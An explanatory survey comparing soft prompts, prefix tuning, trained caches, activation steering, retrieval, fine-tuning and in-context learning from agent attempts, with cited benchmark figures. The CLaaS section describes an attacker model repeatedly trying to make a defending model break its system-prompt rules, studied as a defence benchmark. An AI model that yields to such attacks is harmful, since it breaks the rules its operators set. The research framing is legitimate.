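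Turning vectors into words discards information, such as how close the model came to a different answer. The text version also made poor use of the candidates it received. With 64 candidates instead of 16, the list contained the right answer 44% of the time, up from 33%, but exact match stayed at about 20% in a shorter training run.

The 2.6-point lead for vectors is about 94 test questions, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the vector version included a trained network between the passes, while the text version trained only soft prompts, so some of the lead may come from the extra parameters. A second pass can help the model use what it knows, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Both gains are also small compared with the gain from retrieved documents, which had taken the same frozen model to 49.9% with a ranker.

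### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov and colleagues derived a limit on what any prefix can do inside an attention layer. When a layer processes token i, it computes a score sᵢⱼ for each token j in the input, and the softmax turns these scores into shares. The output tᵢ is an average of the tokens' value vectors vⱼ, weighted by those shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

tᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now put one trained vector in front, with score sᵢ₀ and value v₀. It adds a term to the denominator and changes nothing else. If αᵢ is the share that goes to the new vector, the other shares become

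a′ᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₀) + Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)) = (1 − αᵢ) aᵢⱼ

and the output becomes

t′ᵢ = αᵢ v₀ + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

In the kettle question, suppose the layer is processing the word "return" and gives 0.6 of its attention to "45", 0.3 to "kettle" and 0.1 to everything else. A prefix that takes half of the attention cuts these shares to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "45" still gets twice as much attention as "kettle", and no prefix can change that ratio. A prefix can only pull the output toward v₀, which is the same for every question. A longer prefix can pull in more directions, but when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, the split of attention among the prefix vectors hardly changed from one input to another. Fine-tuning can change the ratio between "45" and "kettle" because it can change the weights that produce the attention scores.

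Small experiments supported the derivation. After fine-tuning, a one-layer transformer that had learned to sort digits in ascending order could sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, compared with 0% when it was given a one-vector prefix instead. Prefixes did much better at selecting among skills a model already had. A model trained on four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to perform, had to guess. Training a prefix for each task raised accuracy to 90–98%.

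A deeper model with the same training could even combine two skills, sorting digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 1% on counting how often each digit appeared. In another small model, a rank-one LoRA learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

This argument supports training weights but doesn't support using text, because the model also treats a text prompt as a prefix, which is under the same restriction in the first layer.

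### What happens in deeper models

The result covers a single layer, and a large model has dozens. The first layer's altered outputs become the second layer's inputs, so the prefix can change attention there. Leaving out the feed-forward networks, and writing H for the frozen matrix that compares two tokens, the next layer's score for tokens i and j is

t′ᵢᵀHt′ⱼ = αᵢαⱼ v₀ᵀHv₀ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHv₀ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) v₀ᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

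The third term depends on the content of token j, so a prefix can draw more attention to all the numbers in a question, for example. Only the last term compares the contents of the two tokens, and it still uses the original H. The prefix therefore can't add a new rule for matching tokens, such as pairing each purchase date with the policy in force that day. But feed-forward networks make the effects much more complicated, and Petrov and colleagues say they don't know how far the limits extend to large pretrained models.

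Other theoretical results seem to conflict. Some prove that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset, while *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes small datasets that a single-layer transformer can't learn through prompt tuning. The results usually differ because the positive proofs can assume a transformer with convenient weights, whereas a developer has to work with an existing one.

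*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example of how pretraining limits what a prompt can do. Its model was pretrained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Soft prompts improved its predictions on new kinds of coins, but they couldn't make it predict optimally when every coin had one of just two biases. A sequence of flips can move such a model's estimate of the bias close to 0.2 or close to 0.8, but no sequence can make it treat those as the only two possible values. Changing the weights allowed more flexible adaptation.

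In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) disagree with Petrov and colleagues about why prefix tuning does poorly on large models. In their experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of deep models considerably, but the results were still bad. They blame the competition for attention between the prefix and the input. If 32 prefix vectors and 32 input tokens all had equal scores, the prefix would take half the attention and could overwhelm the input. With 3,168 input tokens, it would take only 1% and have little effect.

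Their remedy is to take the prefix out of the softmax. The layer computes attention over the input as usual and then adds a separate term:

t″ᵢ = tᵢ + φ(qᵢ)ᵀM

Here qᵢ is the vector that token i uses to score the others, φ is a fixed function, and M is a trained matrix. The added term depends on the token and takes no attention away from the input. The researchers trained two models on three classification tasks, with one example per category. Across the six combinations of model and task, their method averaged 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for an improved version of LoRA, 61.9% for LoRA and 40.6% for ordinary prefix tuning.

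The gap was far larger on one set of mathematics problems, where the new method scored 62.5% and LoRA scored 23.9% after 50,000 training examples. LoRA usually comes close to full fine-tuning when its settings are right, so poor settings may explain part of this gap. The new method is also much less like a prompt than a prefix is, because M is a matrix inside every attention layer and so is closer to a small weight change than to something placed before the question.

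### A trained cache in place of a long document

Learned vectors also have a more specialized use, for long documents that many people ask questions about. For every token, each attention layer computes a key vector, which later tokens use to score that token, and a value vector, which goes into the average. Software stores these vectors in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model it takes up 84 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

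In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced a document's key-value cache with a much smaller trained one. They started with the keys and values of the document's first few hundred or few thousand tokens, then adjusted them by gradient descent with the model frozen. This is a form of prefix tuning in which the prefix replaces a particular text.

A cache trained to predict the document's own words memorized the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on questions that required more than reciting it. The researchers instead had the model read short sections of the document and write questions and answers about them, then trained the cache on these by context distillation.

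Across the benchmarks, the trained caches performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. They could also hold a document too long for the model's context window. A cache trained on a 484,000-token textbook for Kalamang, a language with few speakers, let a model with a 128,000-token window translate about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version condensed by hand.

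The caches also reduced the model's score on MMLU's exam questions less than LoRA did. Enlarging the LoRA addition that stored the textbook lowered the score from 54.7% to 45.3%, while enlarging the cache lowered it only to 54.3%. Training a cache for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, so it makes sense for a long manual that gets thousands of questions but makes little sense for a refund page that changes next week.

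A larger collection needs many caches, which may not work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined pairs of separately trained caches and got sensible answers. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, tested larger combinations using multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patient records. With only the right patient's cache loaded, the model scored 73.6%. With all 20 loaded, it scored 26.0%, worse than the 37.5% it got with no records. Training the caches together, with irrelevant ones present as distractions, raised the score with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. The model still did better, at 87.4%, when given the right record as text.

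How short a cache can be without losing accuracy depends on what is in the document. Caches for technical support notes lost no accuracy even at a hundredth of the original length. For financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the text to 62.7% with a cache half as long and 23.0% with one a hundredth as long.

Hardalov and colleagues then let a retriever choose which caches to load. On the patient records, the caches matched the best result from retrieved text, 75.4%, with 2,673 tokens of context instead of 9,860, which can save a lot of computation. On a set of stories and articles, the caches scored 75.3% and retrieved text 73.9%, and the caches used about half the tokens. Retrieved text did slightly better on the support notes, where answers often need the exact wording, and on the financial reports.

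But learned vectors take up a lot of disk space. At the researchers' figure of 141 mebibytes per 1,000 cached tokens, a patient record compressed twentyfold needs about 82 mebibytes, while the original text is probably around 40 kilobytes.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering makes its change in the middle of the network. At a chosen layer, the program adds a vector w to the model's internal vector h for each token:

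h ← h + αw

α sets the strength. To find w for a patient tone, a shop could run the model on some patient replies and some ordinary ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract the ordinary average from the patient one. This difference-in-means method needs no gradient descent.

A second source of steering vectors is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognizable topic, and each has a direction that a developer can add to the activations. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

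Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*. They tried to make two open Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. A language model gave every reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives the lowest rating the most weight. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and the score is zero if any rating is zero.

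| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2-billion model, 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Plain prompting had the best average score, followed by the methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues group as fine-tuning. But LoReFT, the best of that group, leaves the weights frozen and learns how to alter the activations, so it arguably counts as a learned-vector method. It matched prompting on the smaller model. On the larger one, prompting rose to about 1.07 while LoReFT reached only about 0.77, which suggests that better models gain more from instructions.

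Simple steering vectors failed mainly at controlling the model's output. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, slightly ahead of asking a language model. But adding the same vector strongly enough to insert the concept into the output made the model worse at following the instruction. The task also suits prompting, since an instruction like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to write.

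Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to the sparse autoencoder's poor result in *Steering LLMs?*, and they claim in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Their results are more modest, since the autoencoder came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sets of topics but still did worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's biggest change was in how they chose and named the features. AxBench had relied on labels written by a language model, which often described individual words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also used different layers and sparser autoencoders, though sparsity made little difference. They chose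 the strength for each feature using 20 responses instead of a handful.

So the reply tested better features on easier concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, and the LoRA score came from AxBench's original ones. LoRA would probably do better on the easier concepts as well, so the claimed near-tie is weak evidence. The stronger finding is that, once their labels were accurate, autoencoder features put the right topic into the model's replies almost as often as prompts did. The remaining gap therefore seems to come mostly from worse writing and less attention to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products.

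### Unreadable vectors tied to one model

Lester and colleagues tried to read their soft prompts by looking up the words closest to the trained vectors. When they initialized a vector from an answer label, that label usually remained the closest word. They couldn't otherwise interpret the prompts. Hardalov and colleagues warn that a trained cache may hold personal information that is hard to find or remove, which would be a serious problem with real patient records.

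Vectors also work only with the model that produced them. Another model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers will have a different effect. If the shop changes models, it can keep its policy pages and probably its ranker, but it must retrain every soft prompt, cache and steering vector.

Finally, these methods need access to the model's internals. Training a soft prompt requires computing gradients through all the frozen weights, and using one requires software that accepts vectors as input. Activation steering changes the model's computation partway through, which is why the AxBench comparison used open models.

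## Does context or training teach facts and skills better?

A fair comparison of context and training uses the same model, learning material and test for both. Few studies fully do this. One method usually gets something extra, such as more attempts or practice with the test's format, which can affect the results as much as the choice of method.

### New facts

The simplest way to train facts into a model is to continue its pretraining on documents that contain them. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared this with retrieval from the same Wikipedia text, using three models with about 7 billion parameters. They tested both methods on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States after the models' training data ended.

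Mistral 7B answered 48.1% of questions correctly unaided, 50.4% after training on the text and 87.5% with retrieved passages. Training lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%, while retrieval alone raised it to 58.5%. Adding paraphrases of each passage to the training text steadily improved accuracy, but Mistral still reached only 58.8% with ten paraphrases. All three models did best with retrieval and no training.

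This test suited retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage, so finding that passage supplied the whole answer. The other models' training also didn't include answering questions about the text. On exam questions in five MMLU subjects, where the models already had some of the knowledge, retrieval scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by only a few points. Even those margins slightly overstate retrieval's advantage, because the reported scores use whichever number of passages, from one to five, did best on the test itself.

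In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) added a stronger kind of training. They collected over 10,000 questions about events in 2024, and answering each question required combining several pieces of information. They used LoRA to train one version of each model on the documents and another on questions with their answers. For retrieval, a ranker selected four of 20 passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25%.

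| Model | Unaided | Trained on documents | Retrieval with ranker | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on questions clearly gave better results, but it had a large advantage because the model had already practised on the material behind each test question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions from the same passages that GPT-4 used to write the test questions.

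Some of the gain probably reflects skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of the events. The same kind of training raised Mistral from about 35% to about 80% on an established set of eight-option science questions, and the models had probably seen many of those facts in pretraining. The question-trained models also had an extra output layer for choosing among the options, while the retrieval models had to name the right letter after seeing three examples.

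When facts change, a method also has to preserve what the model knows about the facts that didn't. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with an equal computing budget at each of three stages. At each stage, the methods had to learn 500 facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. A program that keeps rewriting the model's prompt did best on the changed facts, with an F1 of 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of self-distillation, which trained the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions, had a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

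An F1 of 0.24 is still poor, and one running prompt seems a bad place to keep hundreds of facts. The eight methods did not include retrieval, which looks up each fact separately. Retrieval still looks like the safer choice for facts that change often.

### Drawing conclusions from facts

A model fine-tuned on the fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* often can't answer the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", a failure known as the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether the same model does better when the facts are in its prompt. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the whole set in its prompt, except that for the largest sets they included only a random eighth of the documents, because those sets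 were repetitive and long prompts caused interference.

Barrington is one of the fictional celebrities described in a set of 3,600 sentences. With the sentences in the prompt, the model picked the right name for nearly every description. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing, because it always picked names that had come after descriptions in training. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't make A more probable after B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it to get from A to B or from B to A.

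The other tests showed smaller gaps:

- **Reversed comparisons.** From "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. Context did better, but by less than with the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and context did much better than fine-tuning.
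- **A hierarchy of 110 categories.** These were real animals and objects with nonsense names. Context did moderately better overall. Fine-tuning managed some reversals here, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. Both methods struggled with categories for which the training set gave only the parent category.

Lampinen and colleagues then used context to improve the training data. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full training set along with one document and prompted it to list everything it could infer from that document. Fine-tuning on the original facts plus these inferences almost matched context on the celebrities and often beat it on the category hierarchy. The added sentences contained no new information, but they stated conclusions that the model had failed to draw from its weights. Generating them from context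 took extra computation before training.

With a smaller version of Gemini, however, context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the score with context considerably, so the model seems to use a long prompt less well when its words are unfamiliar.

### Skills learned on the job

An agent that works repeatedly in the same environment can learn from its earlier attempts by rereading them or by training on them. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 109 tasks in four environments, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to fix bugs in the Python library xarray, manage files through simulated apps, measure temperatures in a text-based laboratory and repair faulty queries for a financial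 database.

In each environment, the agent received tasks one at a time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn from any of them, and its score was the share that succeeded. It then made at least one more round of 16 attempts, which gave it more experience but didn't count toward the score. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with a new one. Every method had the same task orders, limits on each attempt and source of feedback, and none could learn from a stronger model.

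The context method put up to about 76,000 tokens of complete past attempts and their outcomes before the new task. It kept either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or only successful attempts, with at most one per task. When the context was full, it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones.

Both training methods updated a LoRA addition. GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier, compares each attempt with the average of its group. In self-distillation, the copy of the model that guides training sees a successful attempt, or the feedback if no attempt succeeded. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

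| Method | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context, best attempts, stop when full | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Context, best attempts, drop oldest | 39.4 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Context, successes only, drop oldest | 35.1 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
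| Context, successes only, stop when full | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context, successes only, stop when full, plus GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

All four versions of context beat both training methods on average. The stop-when-full version raised success on xarray bugs from 13.4% to 35.6%, even though attempts at these bugs were so long that only those from about three earlier tasks fit. Self-distillation came last despite having 48 attempts per task, compared with 32 for GRPO. But it took only three training steps per task, while GRPO took eight, so the type of training was not the only difference between them.

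Adding GRPO to the best context method gained only 2.2 points on average and helped in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order. That result alone is weak evidence that GRPO helps, but GRPO raised the average for all four context methods. The largest of these gains was 6.3 points, for best attempts with stop when full, where GRPO helped in all 20 combinations. GRPO also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger environments, which the researchers tested with one task order each.

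Keeping only successful attempts raised the average by 1.6 points when the agent dropped old attempts and by 5.9 when it stopped adding new ones. Most of the benefit came from the apps, where the gains were 11.0 and 15.6 points. On xarray, it lowered success by 4.3 and 2.2 points. The agent rarely fixed a bug there, so discarding its failures probably discarded much of what it had learned about the code.

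The filter also kept fewer attempts per task, which left room for more tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra tasks rather than from removing failures. The filter is also very crude because, unlike the learned case memories described earlier, it does not select past attempts by their similarity to the current task.

### Skipped checks

Past attempts saved the agent from rediscovering how its environment worked. In the apps environment, it almost stopped looking up documentation. But it also skipped steps the current task needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without first querying the data.

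In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the shares from the other three. In one attempt with context alone, it requested $31.25 from each and submitted. In an attempt with GRPO added, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before finishing. With GRPO added, all 16 attempts at this task passed, up from 10 of 16 with context alone, and 7 included a final check of this kind, up from 1.

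GRPO partly restored such checks in all four environments, while lookups of familiar information stayed low. In the database environment, the share of attempts that started with a query fell at first, as it did with context alone, then recovered toward the unadapted model's level. A plausible reason is that all 16 attempts in a group have the same context, so if the ones that check their work succeed more often, training makes checking more likely. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that self-distillation may lack this correction because the copy that guides it has already seen a solution or the feedback.

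It isn't clear that the checks caused the better scores. With GRPO, every attempt at the electricity bill passed, although fewer than half included a final check. In one database task, all 16 attempts with context and GRPO ran a query first, but only 2 passed. None of the 16 attempts with context and self-distillation ran a query first, and 6 passed. Testing whether checks help would require forcing agents to check, or preventing them from checking, and comparing the results.

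For one task order, the researchers also retested the finished agents on tasks they had already seen, using the stored attempts and trained weights together and separately. On xarray, an agent that combined stored attempts with GRPO scored 43.8%, compared with 32.1% with only its trained weights and 23.6% with only its stored attempts. On the apps, stored attempts alone kept most of the benefit, while the trained weights alone did worse than the original model. Training had apparently adjusted the model to work with stored attempts. Stored attempts from each of the other environments improved success on xarray but reduced it on the apps.

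### Written lessons against reinforcement learning

A lesson is usually shorter as a written instruction than as a complete attempt. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a model write such instructions. Their program, the prompt rewriter that did best on changed Wikipedia facts, runs the current instructions on a few training examples. A model then reads the attempts, scores and written feedback and revises the instructions. If the new version does better on those examples, it joins a pool of candidates. The program picks the next candidate to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation example, so that it doesn't keep revising a single early success.

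The researchers compared this with GRPO on six tasks, using the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
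| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100, most of them only to compare candidate prompts. But GEPA also received written feedback, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so better GRPO settings might have narrowed the gap. However, training all the weights instead of a LoRA gave similar results. GRPO scored higher on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems.

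GEPA's largest gains came where a written rule could fix a common mistake. For HotpotQA, the instructions it wrote for another model, GPT-4.1 mini, were to use the second search to look for a linked subject missing from the first results, not to repeat the question. Such a rule can help with every question. In the personalization study described earlier, each user needed something different, and evolving a shared instruction did not improve results.

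### Where weight updates won

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on a task involving hostile users. An 8-billion-parameter model had to obey several rules in its system prompt while an attacking model tried up to three times to make it break one, using feedback from each attempt to improve the next. The defending model learned as it went through 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20.

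The context version kept a log of up to 20,000 tokens of past attacks, outcomes and feedback. The other versions trained a LoRA on the model's attempts. The first column shows how often the finished model obeyed its rules across all 100 scenarios, including those it had already learned from. The second column shows how often the model obeyed its rules during the experiment, in groups of scenarios it had not yet reached.

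| Method | All scenarios | Groups not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Log in context | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% |

Fallah and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to follow every rule at once. Each scenario also combines the rules differently, so past attacks may be little help against the next one. That seems plausible, but the log was a weak form of context because it left out the model's own replies, and so contained no examples of a successful defence. It also filled the prompt with text written to make the model misbehave. Complete successful attempts, like those Mirtaheri and colleagues used, would have made a fairer comparison.

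Self-distillation performed best here but worst in the four agent environments, possibly because the guiding copy received different information. After a failure here, it received a reminder that the message was an attack and that system instructions take priority, which applies in every scenario. In the agent environments, it often received a solution to one task, which may not help with the next.

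### Why the results disagree

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure like differentiation, in which adding two terms becomes subtracting them and "sin" becomes "meep". With a few worked examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. More examples in the prompt hardly changed the result, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data. GEPA also needed little data and reached its best results after 79 to 737 training attempts.

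Training can get more out of a small amount of data by reusing it. When Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates, self-distillation reached a final score of 75.2%, compared with 45.3% when they discarded attempts after one update.

A longer series of tasks should also favor training, because the context has room for only so many old attempts, while the weights keep accumulating changes. The database environment had 44 tasks, about twice as many as the others, and it was the only one where GRPO alone (33.1%) did at least as well as the best context method (32.7%). The difference is far too small to confirm this, and past attempts may be less useful for repairing queries than for the other tasks.

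Optimizing a prompt for a new task can also erase gains on earlier ones. In one of Harrington and colleagues' experiments, a model learned tool use, then questions about financial reports, then biology. GEPA gained almost 40 points on the financial questions but lost nearly all of them during the biology stage, because every stage could rewrite the same prompt. A developer could avoid this loss by saving a separate prompt for each task. Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three.

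The type of task probably matters most. Context does well when the agent can read and reuse the lesson, such as where a function is or which command moves a file. Training seems better suited to habits that must hold across very different situations, and to patterns too subtle to put into words. Harrington and colleagues had models read companies' annual reports and predict whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. GEPA wrote general advice about financial analysis, and predictions for later years got worse. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years. GRPO, like GEPA, did badly, because share prices are noisy and it sometimes rewarded the wrong reasoning. Training therefore helped only with a suitable method.

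Training may also have an advantage on abstract puzzles. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark built on visual pattern puzzles, updating models' weights on a short series of tasks let them solve new ones, while learning through context did not. But the training method taught models to copy a stronger model's reasoning, and most runs used relatively small models on the easiest set of puzzles. Larger models may learn more from examples in the prompt, and nearly all direct comparisons so far have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

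## How much context can a model use, and how much does selection matter?

In 2022, AI21's frozen reader had a window of 2,048 tokens, so its ranker had to leave most of the retrieved passages out of the prompt. Today's windows are about 500 times as large. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up 922,000, according to its entry in TrustList's software directory. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released a day later, has a window of a million tokens, according to its TrustList entry. Flagship Claude models have the same limit.

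A developer could therefore drop retrieval and put a whole library in the prompt. A retriever can miss the new refund page, and a ranker can put it eleventh when the prompt has room for ten pages. A model given the whole library avoids both problems and can combine pages that no search would have returned together.

Many libraries are still too large to fit in a prompt. At 850 tokens a page, 922,000 tokens hold about 1,085 pages. The shop's fifty thousand pages contain more than 42 million tokens, enough to fill that space 46 times. The Wikipedia passages that AI21 searched contain roughly 2.5 billion tokens, enough to fill it more than 2,700 times. A program still has to choose pages from collections like these, although it can now choose a thousand instead of ten. How well models use long prompts determines how many pages it should choose, and whether a library that fits should be included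 whole.

### Finding a passage in a long prompt

Early long-context models used the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle. Liu, Lin and colleagues showed this in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by giving models a question and a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage and kept the rest the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the passage came first or last, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the passage was in the middle. In the worst cases, it did worse than with no passages at all. For such a model, the order of the selected passages can matter as much as which passages are selected.

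Current models have largely overcome this problem for simple lookups. A common test, MRCR, uses a long artificial conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal. The model must then reproduce its answer to one of them, say the third. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for the version with eight such requests. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. A perfect average means that GPT-6 Astra did no worse when the answer was in the middle of the conversation, at least up to half a million tokens. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the standing problems with long prompts.

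The test requires the model to find a passage and copy it, while a support assistant has to apply what it finds. GraphWalks, which fills the prompt with a list of links between points in a network, comes somewhat closer to this. In one version, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, it follows links outward from a starting point for several steps, so each lookup depends on the one before. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's own report, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links but 79.4 on chains of links with prompts of up to a million tokens. With prompts of up to 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on chains.

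Length may not have caused the drop from 91.1 to 79.4, because a longer list also describes a larger network with more to search. Mythos 5 is also two versions behind the current Claude models. But the results suggest that a near-perfect score for finding text is a poor guide to how well a model reasons with it.

### The effect of length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to more cleanly separate finding evidence from using it. They split short problems that models usually solve into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler between them. The filler didn't change the difficulty of the problem itself, and the evidence stayed in one piece where models find it easily.

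The experiments used four kinds of problem: adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), the MMLU exam questions, and writing short programs (HumanEval). To test whether a model could find the evidence, they had it recite the evidence and question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

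The filler in this experiment was essays by Paul Graham, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model copied out the conditions, worked out that x2 was 100, and then wrote that it could not find x3 because it had no value for x2.

Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This made the input the same as in the short version, except that the question was further from the evidence. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. The researchers masked the filler for the first two models and used blank spaces as filler for the other two, whose internals they could not alter.

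| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 | 68.3 → 65.2 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

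Both small models got much worse. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 mostly lost a few points or none, and Gemini improved at mathematics. A Claude model from the same period fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude was probably failing to give a usable answer, perhaps by declining, rather than reasoning badly.

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm, and link this to how models learn positions: training contains relatively few cases in which a model must connect words that are very far apart. That fits the masking results, where only the distance had changed. But some of the loss may come from the mask itself, because masking puts a model in conditions that were absent from its training. Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked filler and only 19.4 with visible spaces, which would be odd if the mask only removed a source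 of distraction.

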